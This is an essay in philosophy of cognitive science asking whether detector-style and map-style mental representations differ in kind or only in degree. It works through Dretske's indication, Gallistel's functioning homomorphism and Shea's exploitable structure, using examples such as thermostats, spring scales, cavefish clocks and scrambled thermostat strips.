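# Structural and indicator representation: a difference of kind or of degree?

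## What is the difference between a detector and an internal map supposed to be?

Cognitive scientists explain much of what people and animals do using mental representations, which are states inside the head that are about something outside it. They might say, for example, that a rat finds its way home because some pattern in its brain stands for the layout of the place. Philosophers tend to give one of two answers when asked what makes an inner state a representation. The state may represent as a smoke alarm does, by occurring when a certain condition holds, or as a street map does, by having parts whose arrangement matches the arrangement of things in the world. Philosophers disagree about whether these are two kinds of representation or two ends of a single range.

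Two simple machines illustrate the contrast. Older household thermostats contain a bimetallic strip, made of two metals that expand by different amounts as they warm. The strip bends with the temperature of the room, and at a certain curvature it closes the circuit that runs the furnace. The other machine is a toy car invented by the philosopher William Ramsey. *Representations gone mental* (Morgan 2013) reproduces his drawing of it. As the car rolls forward, a rudder follows an S-shaped groove inside the car and turns the steering wheel, so the car gets round an S-shaped road without a sensor to detect where the road goes.

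Four terms describe both machines. The vehicle is the physical thing or state that does the representing, which is the curvature of the strip in the thermostat and the shape of the groove in the car. The target is what the vehicle is about, such as the temperature of the room or the course of the road. The content is how the target has to be for the vehicle to be correct, for example that the room is at 68°F, or that the road bends left and then right. The vehicle can be incorrect. A candle held under the strip in a cold room keeps the furnace off, and a car placed on a straight road steers into the verge. The consumer is the part of the system that takes in the vehicle's state and acts on it, which is the circuit and furnace in the thermostat and the rudder and steering in the car. A consumer doesn't need to understand anything. Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020), in *Structural and indicator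 representations*, avoid the older word "interpretation" for the consumer's role because it suggests a little mind inside the machine, and an account of minds can't start by assuming one.

The temperature bends the strip from moment to moment, whereas nothing about the road acts on the groove, and the car succeeds because the bends in the groove come in the same order as the bends in the road. But philosophers disagree about how to classify the strip. Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, counts it as a detector. Gerard O'Brien, who defends map-like representation, uses it as an example of that kind, since its curvature rises and falls in step with temperature. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, likewise treats map-like representations as analog ones, of which a liquid thermometer is a typical one-dimensional case.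 Distinguishing detectors from maps therefore requires definitions as well as examples.

### Indication and recruitment

A detector is a state whose job is to occur when some condition holds. (The literature also says "indicator" and "receptor".) Behind it lies a relation, indication, for which Fred Dretske gave the standard definition. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, started from information. A signal carries the information that something is so when, given the signal and whatever the receiver already knows, the probability of its being so is 1, and when that prior knowledge alone leaves the probability below 1. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if its reading leaves no chance of an empty one. In his later work the same idea appears as indication. Let R be the vehicle's being in a certain state and C a condition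 of the target. Then:

R indicates C if and only if Pr(C|R) = 1.

The relevant probability is that of the target given the vehicle. A smoke alarm that fails to sound in half of all fires can therefore still indicate smoke in this sense, provided it never sounds when there is no smoke.

Dretske required a probability of 1 partly because a lower threshold would let information be lost. Suppose the threshold were 0.9. A signal might make it 0.91 probable that a ball is red and 0.91 probable that it is heavy, but only 0.82 probable that it is both. The signal would then carry each piece of information without carrying the two together. Information could also be lost along a chain in which every link met the threshold. If C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, C may make A only about 0.83 probable. Dretske also thought any lower threshold would be arbitrary. Someone who draws a ball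 unseen from a bag of 94 red and 6 white does not know that it is red, and Dretske saw no reason to grant that they have the information that it is.

He also required the correlation to be lawful. Suppose two neighbouring houses are both at 72°F. A thermometer in one carries information about the temperature of that house but not the other, because it would not read 72°F unless its own room were at that temperature. The neighbour's room could be at any temperature without changing the reading.

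Few real devices are as reliable as this, and there is a weaker definition, which Facchin also takes from Dretske:

R indicates C if and only if Pr(C|R) > Pr(C).

On the weaker definition, the state R only has to make the condition C more probable than it was. (Facchin adds that C must belong to a wider set of conditions, one of which is certain to hold given R.) Suppose a building has a fire on one day in a thousand. When its alarm sounds, the cause is fire one time in five and burnt toast the rest of the time. On the strict definition, the alarm indicates fire-or-toast but not fire. On the weaker definition, it indicates fire because it raises the probability of fire from 0.001 to 0.2, even though it is usually wrong. It is a little unclear how far Dretske himself moved toward the weaker definition. Facchin finds it in Dretske's work of 1988 and 1994, while Nirshberg and Shapiro say only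 that in 1994 he was open to a probability below 1. The 1994 paper, *The explanatory role of information*, draws on mutual information, a statistical measure of how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

Neither version is enough to define representation. As Facchin notes, the level of the sea indicates the position of the moon, but nobody thinks the sea represents the moon. The strict version also rules out error, which a representation must be capable of, because a state that indicates C never occurs without C. Dretske's solution was to add a condition about the state's history. R represents C when natural selection, learning or a human designer recruited R to control some of the system's behaviour because R indicated C.

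The usual example is a cell in the frog's visual system that responds to flies. Natural selection connected the cell to the motor neurons for a tongue snap because its firing correlated with the presence of flies. This gave the cell the function of indicating flies. If it later fires at an airgun pellet, it has failed to perform that function, and this counts as an error, which indication alone does not allow for.

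### Matching structure

A map depends on a special sort of resemblance. A wax figure of Abraham Lincoln resembles Lincoln by sharing properties with him, such as the length of his arms. Nirshberg and Shapiro call this first-order resemblance. A map of Madison need not share any such property with the city, but it preserves relations between places, so points further apart on paper correspond to places further apart on the ground. This is second-order resemblance. The corresponding relations may even be of different sorts, as when differences in curvature match differences in temperature.

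Two ideas from mathematics make "match" exact. Take a metro line with four stations, Airport, Bridge, Castle and Docks, in that order, and a printed map with four dots a, b, c and d from left to right. Let L(x, y) mean that station x comes no later on the line than station y, and let P(p, q) mean that dot p lies no further right than dot q. Let φ (phi) be the mapping that sends each station to the dot with its initial. Then φ is an isomorphism, which means that it pairs the stations with the dots one to one, leaves no dot over, and satisfies, for all stations x and y:

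L(x, y) if and only if P(φ(x), φ(y)).

There are sixteen ordered pairs of stations, including each station paired with itself. L holds for ten of them, and P holds for exactly the corresponding ten pairs of dots.

Now suppose that a tourist leaflet merges Bridge and Castle into one dot, m, for the city centre. The new mapping is no longer one to one, but it is still a homomorphism, for which the condition runs in one direction only:

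if L(x, y), then P(φ(x), φ(y)).

All ten facts about the order of the line are preserved, but the order of the stations can't always be recovered from the leaflet. Bridge and Castle are both mapped to m, and m lies no further right than itself, so the leaflet doesn't rule out that Castle comes before Bridge. Most writers on the subject prefer homomorphism to isomorphism because real maps leave things out. But the definition of homomorphism doesn't limit how much a map can leave out, so a mapping of all four stations to a single dot still qualifies.

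Whether two structures match also depends on how their items are paired. If a printer swaps the middle dots, so that the dots run a, c, b, d, pairing by initials fails, because Bridge precedes Castle but b no longer precedes c. The structures match again if Bridge is paired with c and Castle with b.

With so few constraints, structural matches are easy to find. Morgan points out that a map of the New York subway may have the same pattern of connections as some group of neurons in a reader's brain, even though the map does not represent those neurons. Hardly anything represents itself, even though everything matches itself. Defenders of maps therefore add the condition that a map must be used. Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, a review of Ramsey's book, repeats Ramsey's example of driftwood that happens to lie on an empty beach in the pattern of a route to a nearby lake. The driftwood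 represents nothing until somebody uses it to find the way.

A structural representation, or map for short, is a vehicle that represents because relations among its parts or states match relations in the target, where the system relies on that match to do its task. Philosophers call this reliance exploitation. The relations can hold among parts, as in the groove, whose bends all exist at once, or among states, as in a strip, which has only one curvature at a time. Any structure the strip has lies in the order of the curvatures it could take.

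The psychologist C. R. Gallistel gives a stricter account, which Morgan considers the most plausible available. It requires that the vehicle be homomorphic to the target, that causal relations between the two establish and maintain the match, and that the vehicle guide behaviour towards the target. Ramsey's own example fits this account badly, because the road can be straightened without affecting the groove, and the only causal link between them is that a designer once cut the groove to match the road. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, concludes that the notion can be understood in several ways and doubts that any of them will do what its proponents want.

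### What Ramsey wanted from the distinction

In *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) complains that cognitive scientists increasingly use "representation" to mean little more than an inner state with effects. A structure that only soaks up a chemical is not a pump, even if a biologist calls it one. Likewise, Ramsey argues, anyone who posits a representation must explain what it does that is recognisably representational. He calls this demand the job description challenge. He thinks maps meet it, because a system that steers by an inner model uses the model as a stand-in for the world. Detectors do not, he argues in a later chapter, *The receptor notion and its problems*. A gun contains a firing pin because the pin's movement depends on the trigger, and a gardener may plant a tree because its shadow depends on the sun,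 but neither the pin nor the shadow represents anything. They are causal relays, and on his view so is the frog's cell. Ramsey finds maps mainly in the classical theories that treat thought as computation over symbols, and detectors mainly in neuroscience and in connectionism, the study of artificial neural networks as models of the mind. If he is right, much of what these newer sciences call "representation" is not representation, and psychology is drifting back towards behaviourism.

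### Three ways to deny a difference of kind

Several philosophers reply that detectors and maps do not differ in kind. That reply can mean at least three things, and writers on the topic often switch between them.

The claim that detectors and internal maps do not differ in kind can mean that the two notions pick out the same things. Morgan concludes that whatever meets the conditions for a structural representation also meets Dretske's conditions for a detector, and vice versa. One clear counterexample in either direction would refute this. If a manufacturer cuts each toy car's groove for the road on which the car will run, the groove's shape raises the probability that the road has that shape. That is enough for indication on the weaker definition, so on that definition the toy car would not be a counterexample, even though it looks like a map that detects nothing.

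Or it can mean that detectors are the simplest maps. Nirshberg and Shapiro call them a limiting case: maps whose vehicles have only two states. This commits them to the view that every detector is a map, but not to Morgan's thesis that every map is a detector. Both views can be true because they use "detector" in different senses, though they look incompatible, since a limiting case is normally a small part of a larger class. Morgan applies the word to anything that meets Dretske's conditions, however many states it has, whereas the limiting case is an on-off device, such as the oil light on a dashboard.

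The remaining thesis is that detectors have as strong a claim as maps to count as representations. A fuel gauge makes more distinctions than an oil light, but for Morgan this affects how much each can express, not whether each represents. Someone could accept that and still hold that detectors and maps work by different principles, as photographs and sentences do. The thesis also leaves open whether detectors represent at all. Facchin agrees with Morgan that some detectors meet every condition philosophers have set for maps, but infers that meeting those conditions is not enough to make something a representation.

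Maps and detectors differ in kind only if maps have a feature that detectors lack altogether, and that feature helps explain how the system succeeds at its task. The number of states and the fineness of the grain don't qualify, since both are matters of degree. One candidate is reliance on relations. If somebody recut the toy car's groove with its bends in another order, the car would leave the road, and one can ask whether a thermostat depends in a comparable way on the order of its strip's states. Another candidate is use in the target's absence, although the toy car would fail that test because its groove steers only while the car is rolling.

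Even a feature of this sort might not give Ramsey what he wants, because he needs it to separate representations from things that are not representations. If it only separated two kinds of representation, detectors would still count as representations, and most of the representational talk he wants to remove from neuroscience could stay.

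## Does every detector already resemble what it detects?

Morgan argues that maps and detectors are the same things by comparing Gallistel's definition of a map with Dretske's definition of a detector. Gallistel defines a map as a "functioning homomorphism", a match in structure that the target's effects on the vehicle maintain and that guides behaviour towards the target. The conditions about causes and behaviour rule out more than the structural condition does. A subway map does not represent its reader's neurons, because the neurons don't affect the map. A suntan that deepens with every hour of sunshine meets the causal condition, but it isn't a map of the sunshine, because it doesn't guide anyone into the sun or out of it.

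Dretske's recruitment requirement already includes something close to Gallistel's conditions about causes and behaviour, but not his requirement of homomorphism. If every detector is homomorphic to its target, that extra requirement excludes nothing, and Gallistel's account is what Morgan calls a "notational variant" of Dretske's.

### From the fuel gauge to the oil light

Morgan begins with detectors that have many states. These include several of Ramsey's own examples, such as the thermostat's strip. Fruit flies avoid heat using neurons whose activity varies with the temperature around them. Morgan argues that such detectors are measuring instruments, and that on the standard theory of measurement a device can measure a quantity only if there is a homomorphism from amounts of the quantity to states of the device. People can read the height of the sun from the length of a tree's shadow because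 the shadow lengthens as the sun sinks. Anyone who denies that the strip's curvatures match temperatures in structure would have to deny that thermometers measure temperature. This argument seems right for detectors with many states.

Detectors with only two states are harder cases. Neuroscientists describe some cells as detecting the presence of an edge or a face, which sounds like a yes-or-no task. Morgan doubts that many of these cells work that way. In 1988 Lehky and Sejnowski trained an artificial neural network to work out the shape of an object from its shading. Some of its units came to respond much like the "edge" and "line" cells of the visual cortex, but an analysis of their role suggested that they were extracting the curvature of surfaces, which comes in degrees.

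Morgan argues that even a detector that is only ever on or off has two states, and that the relation between them matches the relation between two states of the world. This is why Morgan counts the oil light, like the fuel gauge, as a measuring instrument. If Morgan is right, every detector meets Gallistel's structural condition.

### A clock that both accounts include

Morgan's test case is the circadian clock, a chemical cycle of about 24 hours that nearly all organisms have. Daylight keeps it in time with the day. Some plants use theirs to turn their leaves towards the coming sunrise, even after days in the dark. Gallistel once called the circadian clock perhaps the simplest well-documented functioning homomorphism between brain and world. Dretske also counts it as a representation.

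The circadian clock is an unusual detector. A smoke alarm sounds because there is smoke now, but the clock runs by itself and light only corrects it. Nothing happening at 3 a.m. has to cause its state at that hour. *Circadian clocks signal future states of affairs* (Pridmore 2022) contrasts it with more familiar biological signals, such as those in an infant's rooting reflex, which organisms produce and act on at once. Viera's *Representation Without Informative Signalling* argues that the mammalian clock represents the time of day without controlling behaviour through signals whose content is the time of day. If so, the clock is a poor model for the frog's fly cell, which affects behaviour by signalling to the tongue. Still, the clock's state makes some hours more probable than others, and natural selection presumably kept it for that reason, so Dretske's account can include it.

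Morgan pairs it with the clock of *Phreatichthys andruzzii*, a blind fish that has lived in total darkness beneath the Somali desert for between 1.4 and 2.6 million years. Morgan describes this clock as a vestige with a 47-hour period, which helps to regulate the fish's metabolism but does not respond to any outside cycle that it guides behaviour towards. If so, the clock would represent nothing on either account. Morgan takes this to show that a map needs the causal link to the world that a detector has.

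The experiments on this fish do not support the description. *A Blind Circadian Clock in Cavefish Reveals that Opsins Mediate Peripheral Clock Photoreception* (Cavallari, Frigato and colleagues, 2011) does report that the clock does not respond to light, since fish kept in twelve hours of light and twelve of darkness showed no daily rhythm in their swimming. But fish kept in constant darkness and fed at the same hour every day for a month became more active a few hours before each meal, and their clock genes kept cycling during two days of fasting afterwards. The 47-hour period comes from cultured tail-fin cells at 22°C, after a steroid drug had started their rhythm. At 29°C the period was 38 hours.

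So the clock does respond to an outside cycle, and in the tank it helps to prepare the fish for food. If its target is mealtimes, it appears to meet all of Gallistel's conditions. Whether it meets Dretske's depends on its history, because the experimenters invented the feeding schedule. If food has never reached the caves at regular hours, natural selection cannot have kept the clock for predicting meals, and Dretske would have to say that a month of learning recruited it. If learning didn't do it either, the fish has a map that is not a detector, which Morgan says cannot exist. This counterexample depends on several assumptions, and Morgan could avoid it by adding a condition about history to Gallistel's account. Still, the cavefish no longer supports the thesis. Even if both definitions had excluded it, it would only have illustrated the thesis, because a test needs a case on which the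 definitions might disagree.

### A series of springs

Nirshberg and Shapiro, in their article in *Synthese*, argue for a similar conclusion with an imaginary set of spring scales. The first, spring1, stretches by 1 cm when the load reaches 1 g, and then doesn't move again until the load reaches 2 g. Loads of 1.4 g and 1.9 g therefore leave it at the same length. It still preserves the order of weights. For any loads w and v:

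if w ≤ v, then length(w) ≤ length(v).

The mapping from loads to spring1's positions is a homomorphism, and Nirshberg and Shapiro see no reason to deny that spring1 can represent weight. It moves in jumps, but so does a digital watch, and a grocer could weigh potatoes with it. Spring2 moves only at every 2 g, so it cannot pick out a load of exactly 3 g, but its mapping is also a homomorphism. The same is true of spring4, spring8 and spring16, and of springN, which moves only once, when the load reaches 100 kg.

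SpringN is a switch with two lengths. When it is longer, the load is at least 100 kg with probability 1, and when it is shorter, the load is below 100 kg with probability 1, so it indicates weight in Dretske's strict sense. Resemblance doesn't seem to stop at any particular spring in the series, so Nirshberg and Shapiro conclude that springN resembles weight too, just as a map of Madison that shows only the lakes still resembles Madison. If they are right, detectors are a limiting case of maps.

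The problem with this argument is that a series of small steps can contain a sharp break. A regular polygon with 100 sides is much like one with 99, and so on down to the triangle, but two straight sides cannot enclose an area. Similarly, if a spring has three lengths, one lies between the other two, just as one range of weights lies between two others, but a spring with only two lengths has none in between. Spring1 also stretches as far between 2 g and 3 g as between 3 g and 4 g, so equal differences in length match equal differences in weight. SpringN has only one difference in length, so there is no other to compare it with.

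The ends of a series can differ even if there is no sharp break between them. Some people are bald, although losing a single hair never makes anyone bald. Morgan uses this example and accepts that detectors and maps may differ in degree, but not in a way that settles which of them represent.

A further problem is that the series does not have to end with a switch. Suppose the step keeps doubling, as it does for the first few springs, and no load exceeds 100 kg. After fifteen doublings the step is 32.768 kg, and the spring has four possible lengths. After sixteen it is 65.536 kg, and the spring has two. After seventeen it is 131.072 kg, and the spring never moves, so for these loads it is effectively a rigid rod. Yet the rod satisfies the condition above, because its length is the same under every load, so it is never longer under a lighter one. If small changes preserve resemblance all the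 way from spring1 to the switch, one more such change preserves it in the rod.

Nirshberg and Shapiro could reply that no system could exploit a rod to weigh anything. That is true, because knowing the rod's length doesn't change the probability of any weight. The switch is useful because its state indicates something about the load. Both the rod and the switch satisfy the order condition, so that condition cannot explain why only the switch is useful.

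### How easily two structures match

Plebe and De La Cruz (2018), in *Neural Representations Beyond "Plus X"*, trace the trouble to measurement theory, which maps things in the world to numbers. Mathematicians can prove when such a mapping exists and how far it is unique. Philosophers and psychologists borrowed the idea but replaced the numbers with the mind, which may be vaguer than the things it is supposed to measure. Systems "embarrassingly alien to representations" then turned out to meet the homomorphism condition too. Defenders responded by requiring a homomorphism plus something else, such as Gallistel's conditions about causes and behaviour.

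A match in order between a detector and what it detects means little when each has only two states. If a warning lamp has n levels of brightness and an engine has n levels of oil pressure, an engineer can assign a different brightness to each pressure in n! ways (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). Only one of these preserves the order, with the dimmest light for the lowest pressure and so on up. A random assignment therefore has a 1 in 120 chance of preserving the order with five levels, but a 1 in 2 chance with two.

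A defender of maps should probably count reversed order as a match too. Morgan treats the length of the tree's shadow as homomorphic to the sun's height, even though the shadow gets shorter as the sun climbs. A fuel gauge would also work if its needle moved left as the tank filled. Counting both directions doubles the number of successful assignments.

| Number of states | Possible assignments | Chance that order is preserved | Chance that order is preserved or reversed |
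|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 in 2 | certain |
| 3 | 6 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 |
| 4 | 24 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 12 |
| 5 | 120 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 60 |

With two states, the structural match cannot fail. One dashboard light might come on when the oil pressure is low, and another might go out. Both are useful to a driver who knows which is which. If a mechanic wires one of them backwards, the driver gets the wrong message, but the light's two states still line up with the two states of the oil. The fault is in how each state is paired with its condition and with the driver's response. The structural match therefore cannot explain why a two-state device works, because a broken one has it as well. With five states the match can fail, so its presence might help to explain why a device works.

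Artiga makes a similar point with crickets, which listen for the ultrasonic calls of hunting bats. Suppose that a cell in the cricket's ear is on when there is ultrasound and off when there isn't, that it fires 50 times as fast when on, and that the ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of the ordinary background noise. Then the relation "fires 50 times as fast as" between the cell's two states matches the relation "has 20,000 times the frequency of" between the two sounds. Any other pair of numbers would have given a match too. Artiga accepts that such cells count as maps on a loose definition, but argues that this settles little, because a stricter definition could require the cricket to use the relation between the two states.

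Other detectors do not preserve the obvious order at all. Suppose a machine for grading eggs has a detector that switches on only for eggs between 50 g and 60 g. The detector is off for a 45 g egg, on for a 55 g egg and off for a 65 g egg, so its activity preserves neither the order of the weights nor the reverse order. Yet it indicates with a probability of 1 that an egg is in the middle range, and it grades eggs as reliably as springN picks out heavy loads.

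Nirshberg and Shapiro could instead compare eggs by how close they are to 55 g. If one egg is at least as close to 55 g as another, the detector is at least as active for it. The detector then does match its target, but only in how far eggs are from 55 g. The only thing about the detector that favors this relation over the order of weights is that it produces a match.

Sameness is the only relation that every perfectly reliable detector must preserve. If two eggs weigh the same, the detector is in the same state for both, because its state depends on weight. The rigid rod preserves sameness too. If preserving sameness is enough for resemblance, every such detector resembles what it detects, but saying so adds nothing to the fact that the detector's state depends on its target. If resemblance requires matching the order of weights, springN resembles its target and the egg detector doesn't,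 even though both are reliable switches.

Nirshberg and Shapiro also wonder how a collection of detectors could represent anything if each detector did not resemble its object. They suggest that using a state with no such correspondence would be like reading tea leaves. But a detector's state is already correlated with its target, whereas tea leaves are not correlated with the events people use them to predict. And the arrangement of dots on a metro map can resemble the line without each dot resembling a station.

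### What Gallistel requires

As Artiga explains, Gallistel calls representations that preserve only sameness "nominal". The numbers on football shirts are an example. If the player who scored and the player who committed a foul both wore number 7, they were the same player, but nobody learns anything about the players by adding 7 to 4. Gallistel ranks nominal representations as the most impoverished kind, and on Artiga's reading he thinks the difference between rich and impoverished structures separates genuine representations from the rest. If that is right, Gallistel's account is not a notational variant of Dretske's, because a detector can meet Dretske's conditions while preserving only sameness.

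In *Learning and Representation* (2008), Gallistel defines a representation as signals and symbols together with the operations on them. His main example is dead reckoning, in which an animal keeps track of its position by adding up its movements. Suppose an ant walks 3 m east from its nest and then 4 m north. Let a and b be these two stretches of the journey, let s(a) and s(b) be the ant's internal symbols for them, and let ⊕ be whatever operation its brain uses to combine symbols. The system works if:

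s(a + b) = s(a) ⊕ s(b).

The ant's brain combines the two symbols into one for the ant's present position, 5 m from the nest, and can use that symbol to set a course home. Here an operation in the brain matches a process in the world. The match also depends on memory. Gallistel points out that if the stored total shrank over time, the brain would represent the animal as getting closer to home while it sat still.

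A honeybee's circadian clock helps it calculate the direction of food. A forager can find the food's compass direction by adding the direction of the sun to the angle between the sun and the food. If the sun is at 120° and the food is 30° clockwise from it, the food is at 150°. An hour later the sun will have moved, so the bee's brain needs a time-of-day signal, which the clock supplies. In bees, at least, the clock therefore does much more than trigger activities at set times.

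In a revised version of the chapter, Gallistel (2017) adds that a receiver which cannot represent any states of the world cannot extract the information in a signal and can only respond to it. This description seems to fit a thermostat well, and perhaps the connection between the frog's fly cell and its tongue.

Morgan quotes an earlier passage in which Gallistel requires representations to enter into processes of inference, but regards the difference as superficial because Gallistel also describes representation simply as the control of behaviour. This objection has some merit, since Gallistel counts the clock itself as a functioning homomorphism, and clocks occur in plants, which presumably don't calculate compass directions. Gallistel's account may just be looser in some places than in others. On the stricter reading, though, having more states would not turn a detector into a map. A thermostat's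 strip can take on a continuous range of curvatures, but the circuit responds only to whether the strip has passed a single point, and nothing in the thermostat adds or subtracts temperatures.

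## Does the system use the relations among its states?

The main defence of a difference in kind is that, although a detector's states match the states of its target, the system does not use the match. A driver with a street map, by contrast, finds the way by using the relations among the lines on the map.

### Sensitivity to a relation

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the most exact version of this idea. Let V be a relation among vehicles and H a relation among things in the world. Shea requires a match between them that holds in both directions, as it did between the metro line and the printed map. But even the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London, he remarks, already matched the towns and rivers of India, under some mapping, before the Survey of India began. What the surveyors achieved was a match between a relation that people can easily see, distance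 on paper, and a relation that mattered to the colonial government, distance on the ground. So Shea counts a structural match as exploitable only if it meets two conditions:

- processing in the system is systematically sensitive to V; and
- H, and the things that stand in it, matter to the system's tasks.

"Systematically" means that the relation has the same effect no matter which pair of vehicles stands in it. If V comes in degrees, the effect must vary with the degree.

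Shea's model case is the place cells of the rat's hippocampus, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular spot. That alone would make them only a set of detectors. But cells for neighbouring spots also tend to activate one another, and when the rat rests they fire in sequences that correspond to routes. Shea supposes that the rat chooses a route by picking the shortest sequence. If so, its brain is sensitive to a relation among cells (which one activates which), and this relation matches one that matters to a hungry rat (which places are close together). The colours of the cells may also match something, but nothing in the rat's brain responds to them.

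Vervet monkeys, by contrast, don't use the relations among their alarm calls. They give one call for eagles, another for leopards and a third for snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards are higher than snakes. One can define a relation among the calls that matches "higher than" by pairing the eagle call with the leopard call, the leopard call with the snake call, and the eagle call with the snake call. Since each predator has its own call, the same can be done for any relation among the predators. There are 2⁹ = 512 such relations, because there are nine ordered pairs of predators, counting each predator paired with itself. But a vervet that hears the eagle call responds to that sound without comparing it with the other two. The calls therefore fail Shea's first condition, and he concludes that vervets exploit three correlations and no structure.

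### A thermostat with scrambled states

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, put the idea in causal terms. On their account, a system exploits a resemblance if making the vehicle more or less like its target would make the system more or less successful. Consider the toy car that steers by a groove. Recutting the groove changes where the car goes, but whether the car stays on the road also depends on the road. If builders relaid the road to suit the new groove, the car would do as well as before. Its success depends on the fit between groove and road, and not on the shape of either one alone. (They also hold that maps, unlike detectors, give a system an internal source of control, which is a separate criterion.)

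They then apply this to a thermostat. Ordinarily, the strip's curvature at 33°C is closer to its curvature at 34° than at 17°. They imagine an intervention that makes the 33° curvature closer to the 17° one. They argue that the thermostat will still work as long as the strip takes on that curvature because the room is at 33°, and the curvature puts the furnace into the right state for that temperature. They conclude that the resemblance was "epiphenomenal", meaning that it was present but did not contribute to how the thermostat worked. This is the rearrangement test, in which one changes the relations among a vehicle's states, keeps each state paired with the same condition, and sees whether the system still works.

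Whether the system uses the relations among its states depends on the consumer. Suppose the tip of a strip can stop at five positions, and normally stands at 1 mm when the room is at 14°C, 2 mm at 16°C, 3 mm at 18°C, 4 mm at 20°C and 5 mm at 22°C. Three consumers could use the tip's position.

- A look-up table has a separate wire at each position. The wires at 1, 2 and 3 mm turn the furnace on, and the wires at 4 and 5 mm turn it off.
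- A threshold switch has one contact between 3 and 4 mm. The furnace runs whenever the tip is to the left of it.
- A proportional heater gives 0.5 kW for every millimetre between the tip and the 5 mm mark. Its output falls from 2 kW at 14° to nothing at 22°, which is what the room needs.

Suppose someone scrambles the strip so that the five temperatures put the tip at 3, 5, 2, 1 and 4 mm, and an electrician rewires the table to match. The wires at 2, 3 and 5 mm now turn the furnace on, and those at 1 and 4 mm turn it off.

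| Room | Usual position | Scrambled position | Rewired table | Threshold switch | Proportional heater (heat needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14° | 1 mm | 3 mm | on | on | 1.0 kW (2.0) |
| 16° | 2 mm | 5 mm | on | off (wrong) | 0 kW (1.5) |
| 18° | 3 mm | 2 mm | on | on | 1.5 kW (1.0) |
| 20° | 4 mm | 1 mm | off | on (wrong) | 2.0 kW (0.5) |
| 22° | 5 mm | 4 mm | off | off | 0.5 kW (0) |

The rewired table works as well as before. The switch leaves the furnace off when the room is at 16° and runs it at 20°, while the heater gives the wrong amount of heat at every temperature.

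This comparison may seem unfair because only the table got an electrician. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski do not say how far the experimenter may alter the consumer, and the result depends on it. If nobody alters anything, the table also fails with the scrambled strip, making the same two mistakes as the switch. If every alteration is allowed, every device passes, because the electrician could replace the heater with five wires and five fixed outputs. The test separates the devices only if the experimenter keeps each consumer's way of working and resets its adjustable parts. For the switch, that means moving the contact or reversing which side of it turns the furnace on. For the heater, it means changing how much the output rises or falls with each millimetre and where it reaches zero.

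Neither adjustment would fix this scrambled strip, because no single contact can separate 2, 3 and 5 mm from 1 and 4 mm. A table can work with all 120 ways of assigning the five temperatures to the five positions. The switch can work with the 24 that put the three colder temperatures together at one end. The heater can work with only two, the usual order and its exact reverse. So reliance on the relations among states seems to come in degrees, although the table is clearly distinct from the other two devices because it doesn't rely on them at all.

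### Which kind of consumer does a thermostat have?

A household thermostat whose strip closes a contact when it bends past a threshold would stop working properly under most rearrangements of the strip's states. This is a problem for Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, who chose the thermostat to show that detectors still work after such rearrangement.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's numbers change the spacing of the thermostat's states but keep them in order of temperature. Suppose the contact is at 20 mm, and the tip stands at 17 mm when the room is at 17°, at 21 mm when it is at 33° and at 34 mm when it is at 34°. The 33° position is then 4 mm from the 17° position and 13 mm from the 34° position, as they require, and the furnace still runs at 17° and stays off at 33° and 34°. If the 33° position were at 18 mm instead, the furnace would heat a room that was already at 33°. They exclude that case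 by stipulating that each state still has the right effect on the furnace. Their example therefore shows that the spacing of a thermostat's states doesn't need to match the spacing of temperatures, but not that a thermostat can do without the order of its states, unless a lookup table has replaced the switch.

A consumer that takes in one state at a time never responds to the other states the vehicle could have been in. This is true of the switch, which at 2 mm responds only to the tip being to the left of the contact, wherever the tip would have been at some other temperature. It is equally true of the heater, whose output at 2 mm depends only on the distance from 2 mm to the 5 mm mark, so it is no reason to deny that the switch depends on relations among the strip's states while accepting that the heater does. The relations matter to both because each follows a single rule for all the states,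 so only some ways of pairing states with temperatures will work.

Artiga overlooks this in discussing light-sensitive cells that fire at different rates in different light. He uses a similar test, checking whether a system would do better or worse if the match between relations became closer or looser. The cricket's ultrasound cell shows no reliance on the match, because the cricket would escape from bats just as often if a drug made the cell fire 100 times as fast when on as when off, instead of 50 times. Artiga thinks the light-sensitive cell is similar, because one could describe it by listing each firing rate with its light level and effect. Such a list would also describe the proportional heater accurately, but the heater would still fail when scrambled. Whether the light-sensitive cell would still work if its firing rates were rearranged depends on whether the cells that receive its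 signals respond to the rates by a common rule or to each rate separately.

### One state at a time

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's causal account suggests that the proportional heater exploits structure, since the heater fails when the structure is lost. Maley's *Structural and Analog Representation* groups maps with thermometers, and would probably group the heater's strip with them too. Judging by what Shea writes about honeybees, his account suggests that the heater does not exploit structure.

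A forager that has found nectar dances in the hive, and other bees use the dance to work out which way to fly. Differences between dances correspond systematically to differences between directions. Yet a bee deciding where to fly uses one dance, and nothing in the bee compares it with another. Shea therefore denies that the dance is a structural representation. He calls the dances "organized", a term he takes from Peter Godfrey-Smith. Because the dances are organized, the same mechanism can handle directions that no bee has danced before, and a slightly wrong dance still sends bees in roughly the right direction.

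The heater has these advantages too. In a room at 17°, the tip stands at 2.5 mm and the heater gives 1.25 kW, though nobody set it up for 17° in particular. If the strip sticks half a millimetre out of place, the output is wrong by only a quarter of a kilowatt. The rewired table has no wire at 2.5 mm, and a small slip can move the tip from a wire that turns the furnace on to one that turns it off. So the heater, like the bee dance, depends for its success on how its states are ordered and spaced, but it uses only one state at a time.

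For Shea, a structural representation has several parts that the system uses together in a single task, though not necessarily at the same instant. In one of his examples, a class list gives each name a colour, from blue for the lowest test scores to red for the highest. A teacher who looks up one pupil's colour uses only the correlation between colour and score, but a teacher who compares colours to pair pupils with very different scores uses a relation among the colours. A similar system is easy to build from two identical bimetallic strips, one indoors and one outdoors, and a fan that draws in outside air whenever the indoor strip bends further. The fan responds to a relation between the strips' states, "bends further than", which matches "is hotter than". If someone scrambled which bend goes with which temperature, in the same way for both strips, each strip would still indicate its own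 temperature, but the fan would often run at the wrong times.

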